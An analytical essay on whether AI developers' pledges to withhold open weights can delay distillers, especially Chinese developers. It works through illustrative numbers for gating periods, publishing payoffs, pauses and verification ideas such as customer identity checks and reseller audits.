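Here $d$ is how long the developer waits before general sale, $c$ is how long a distiller needs to match the model once it can buy the model's answers, and $T$ is how long a follower needs without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that $T$ is 12 months and $c$ is 5. If the developer sells access immediately, its pledge delays a follower's matching model until 5 months after release. If it first restricts the model to trusted partners for 4 months, the delay is 9 months.

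The table shows the delay for other gating periods. In the last column, a rival outside the pledge starts selling an equally good model after 2 months.

| Months of gated access | Delay with no rival | Delay with a rival selling after 2 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 |

If the developer has no rival, each month of gating delays followers by another month until the seventh. Gating for longer adds no delay, because a follower can catch up by then without distillation. If there is a rival, gating adds no delay after the second month, because distillers can buy access to the rival's model instead.

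Gating can add at most $T - c$, the time that distillation saves. The disagreement between CNAS and Lambert is about how long this is. If Lambert is right that Chinese developers would do nearly as well without distillation, $T$ might be 6 months rather than 12, and gating could add only one month. Defences against distillation can also add at most $T - c$. If $T$ is 12 months and defences raised $c$ from 5 months to 8, the pledge would delay release by 8 months without gating, and gating could then add only another 4.

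The effect of a pledge also depends on whether the company already withholds its weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already withhold the weights of their strongest models, so a pledge from them would delay nothing today and would only stop them from releasing those weights later. A pledge from Moonshot or DeepSeek would have an immediate effect, because those companies release the weights of their best models.

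A five-month delay could be useful against hacking, because a software company can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers get an equally good one. The delay looks much less useful in biology. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Five months hardly helps with that. The delay also doesn't grow over time, so after three years of a pledge like this, open-weight models would still be five months behind.

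### Who would have to join?

An effective pledge has to cover both the companies that sell access to strong models and the companies able to train on those models' outputs. Some companies, including Alibaba, are in both groups.

One seller outside the pledge could supply every student model. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a closed model that scored at least 155 on its index. The best, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped selling access and Meta hadn't, distillers could have used Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 155, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 152. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so with this 4-point drop, the best teacher model available to distillers would have been about two months behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

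The same problem is worse among the companies that train on the answers, because only one of them has to publish a model for everyone to have it. American agencies have accused six Chinese developers of distillation. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding back a dangerous model (an invented figure), the chance that all six would do so is only 26%. Once one of them publishes, the others can learn from its model without any accounts at OpenAI or Anthropic. In one respect the published model is better to learn from than the original, because they can calculate its probabilities for any text, which closed providers don't allow.

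The developers' decisions aren't really independent, though. An order from Beijing would cover all six, so an agreement with the Chinese government would be worth more than pledges from five of the companies. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it's in China's interest too. According to his November essay, the White House has so far taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls well short of an agreement on weights.

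American companies may not want such pledges either. In July, 32 companies and industry groups, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They admitted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also lists Google as a signatory and identifies Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

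The companies that signed the letter were objecting to government restrictions, so they could still make a voluntary pledge. OpenAI signed it while keeping its own flagship model closed. But most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and Hedlin argues that the US will cede the field to China unless it makes safer ones of its own. That is a reason to hesitate over any American restraint, though a pledge could meet much of the objection by covering only models more capable than any with published weights. American developers could then release models to compete with Kimi and Qwen while withholding more capable ones.

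### Why stay outside?

Publishing weights has been good for Chinese developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives by March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It describes a loop in which wide use speeds up improvement, which leads to wider use. Webster adds that publication helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Companies short of chips also can't easily serve all their users while training the next model, so it helps if users run the current one elsewhere.

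Keeping a model closed may be less rewarding for Chinese developers than for OpenAI. Luong notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. In January, Moonshot charged $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index.

The table gives invented payoffs for one developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. The developer gets 3 points if nobody publishes, because the world is safer and it earns income from selling access. It gets 5 if it is the only one to publish, and 2 if others publish too and it has to share the attention. It gets 0 if it withholds the model while someone else publishes.

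| This developer's choice | Everyone else withholds | Someone else publishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Withhold | 3 | 0 |
| Publish | 5 | 2 |

Publishing is worth 2 points more than withholding in both columns, so the developer publishes whether it expects the others to publish or withhold. If every developer reasons this way, each gets 2 points, though each would have got 3 if all had withheld. A pledge by some developers doesn't change this for a developer outside the pledge. If all of the outsider's competitors in the open-weight market join, the outsider moves from the right-hand column to the left, where publishing is worth 5 points instead of 2 and withholding is worth 3 instead of 0. It still gains 2 points by publishing, and it can train on answers bought from the companies that made the pledge.

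A penalty of more than 2 points for publishing, or an equally large reward for withholding, would reverse the choice. The penalties under discussion mostly target distillation rather than publishing. CNAS proposes first sanctioning resellers and barring American companies from providing AI services to the accused Chinese developers, then freezing those developers' assets if they don't stop distilling. A developer that stopped could still publish, perhaps a few months later than before.

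Banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which some officials reportedly considered in July, would reduce Chinese developers' reward for publishing weights. Amodei opposes a ban because criminals wouldn't obey it. He is right about that, but he doesn't account for the ban's effect on the developers. Even so, the developers would keep their users in the rest of the world, and law-abiding American businesses would lose cheap models.

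Closed developers might find it easier to offer a reward. They could grant the training rights that Sequoia Capital proposes, but only to companies that keep the resulting weights private. Those companies would then no longer need to take the teacher's answers without permission. This would probably work better in Europe than in China, because American providers don't sell to Chinese companies at all.

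The payoffs would change in another way if a developer came to fear the model itself. Suppose a series of attacks on Chinese companies raised the developer's payoff from 3 to 6 in the case where nobody publishes. Withholding would then be the better choice as long as everyone else withheld, but publishing would still be better once another developer published. With these payoffs, developers would have less need for punishment than for assurance that the others would withhold.

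Moonshot may already be partway there, since it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing the model. But it aimed only not to exceed what already existed, and a developer that bases its limits on what others have released will loosen them whenever a less careful developer publishes.

### What if the teacher slows down?

A developer that relies on distillation can't copy a model that hasn't been built. *America First*, a newsletter article written shortly after K3's release, uses this point to question the need for a treaty with China. People who warn that China will overtake a slower America often also say that Chinese models depend on copying American ones. If they do, slowing American models might also slow Chinese ones. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each non-American model derives from the public abilities of American ones.

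An important difference between a pause and a ban on publishing weights is that the teacher keeps improving under a ban, and so does the student. If the leading developers instead stop improving their models for 12 months, a distiller with the invented lag of 5 months catches up after 5 months and then has to make progress by itself for the other 7. The table shows what happens depending on how fast it can do that, with all progress measured in months of the leaders' usual pace.

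| Follower's pace without a better teacher | Progress of open-weight models in the year | Follower's lead when the pause ends |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5 months | 0 |
| A quarter of the leaders' usual pace | 6.75 months | 1.75 months |
| Half | 8.5 months | 3.5 months |
| The same | 12 months | 7 months |

Without a pause, open-weight models would have progressed by 12 months. If the follower depends completely on its teacher models, the pause cuts that progress by more than half, without requiring an agreement from Beijing. If it doesn't depend on them at all, the pause doesn't slow it and only lets it take the lead.

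The real pace is hard to estimate. Even a follower that has always stayed 12 months behind without distilling may have relied on the leaders' published methods and former employees, so it might not keep up that speed on its own. Chinese developers can clearly do original work. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, among open frontier models. Such designs are now standard at leading developers. Moonshot improved K3 a great deal in three months, apparently mostly by reinforcement learning. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. Their own pace is therefore probably well above zero and below the leaders', so a long American pause would slow open-weight models but eventually let the followers overtake.

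The economist Christian Catalini raised roughly this worry when over a thousand employees of AI companies called for ways to pace AI development. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" he asked, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The employees conceded that no company or country will slow down unilaterally. Their letter, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

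Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland is right about a pause of that length, but in the example above, a pause of under five months would end before the follower caught up. The pause would affect the follower later, when it ran out of better models to copy.

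A short pause also can't slow followers unless it slows the leader. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The group expects that if developers waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two months later. A follower that depends on American models would be delayed by the same amount at most.

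Slowing the leading developer also conflicts with blocking distillation from its models. Defences against distillation make followers lag further behind, but they also push them to build their own sources of data, after which their progress no longer depends on the leader's. In Interconnected, Kevin Xu suggests that allowing some distillation may be a good way to keep a competitor behind, though he warns that hardworking students can still surpass their teachers. A government that plans to rely on a pause should want followers to keep depending on distillation, while one that plans to rely on withheld weights should want to block it. Nobody has good enough data on how dependent followers are to say which is better.

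### What could a pledge add?

A pledge not to publish weights is unusually easy to verify because publication is public, while promises about distillation are much harder to check. The terms below draw on proposals for company practice and government policy, but none of the sources proposes attaching them to a pledge about weights. Most of the tests have no published source.

**Customer checks.** Members could agree to sell their strongest models only to customers whose identity and ownership they have verified. To test this, an auditor could try to open accounts with false documents and inspect a random sample of existing accounts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun doing so. The evaluators' job is to verify safety commitments, but they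 could also audit customer records if customers' confidentiality allows it.

Members could require cloud companies and other intermediaries to run the same checks. CNAS recommends closer scrutiny of any new intermediary that shares servers, staff, payment channels or routing patterns with a blacklisted one, since resellers often reopen under another name. A pledge could fill a gap in current law. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access as a controlled item, so putting a reseller on the Entity List may not stop American companies from serving it.

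An auditor could test the rule by buying access from a reseller in Hong Kong and sending a harmless prompt that contains a random phrase. Each member would then have to find the account that sent the phrase. If the request went through Amazon, Amazon would have to search, because it promises not to show customers' prompts to the model's developer. Repeating the test with 50 resellers would show roughly how many routes remain open.

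Members of a pledge could agree to report suspicious accounts to one another. CNAS suggests that an industry forum hire outsiders to probe its members' defences. They could run a mock distillation campaign across several providers and count how many exchanges they collect before the providers realise the accounts are connected. Members would still face antitrust risk. Sokhansanj notes that the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information ran only until 30 September 2026 while Congress considered a longer renewal.

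Developers that train on other models' answers could promise to stop, but that promise would be the hardest part of a pledge to define. The pledge would have to either cover or exclude the grey area that Interconnects describes, in which a closed model's outputs reach another model only through an intermediate tool. Inspectors would also need access to training records, because tests on a finished model rarely show where its abilities came from. The developers that most need watching would probably refuse to open those records to foreign inspectors.

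Members could tie the pledge to how far open-weight models lag behind their own. If the lag became too short, they could agree to restrict access to their new models for longer. They could also be free to release a model's weights once someone else had released an equally capable open-weight model, since withholding them would no longer protect much. This would make the pledge easier to keep, and an outsider would gain less from releasing weights because it would no longer have the open-weight market to itself. But it would also let the least careful developer decide when everyone else may release weights.

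The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by task, so it should be measured on tasks relevant to the danger a pledge addresses. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture, compared with four months overall. For a pledge about hacking, that means using hacking tests and keeping some of them private so that developers can't train for them.

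Such a trigger also couldn't rely on a single pair of models. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap even though the central estimates are almost 7 points apart. Averaging several releases would give a steadier figure, but releases come months apart, so the members might not learn that the lag had become too short until after the next open-weight model was out.
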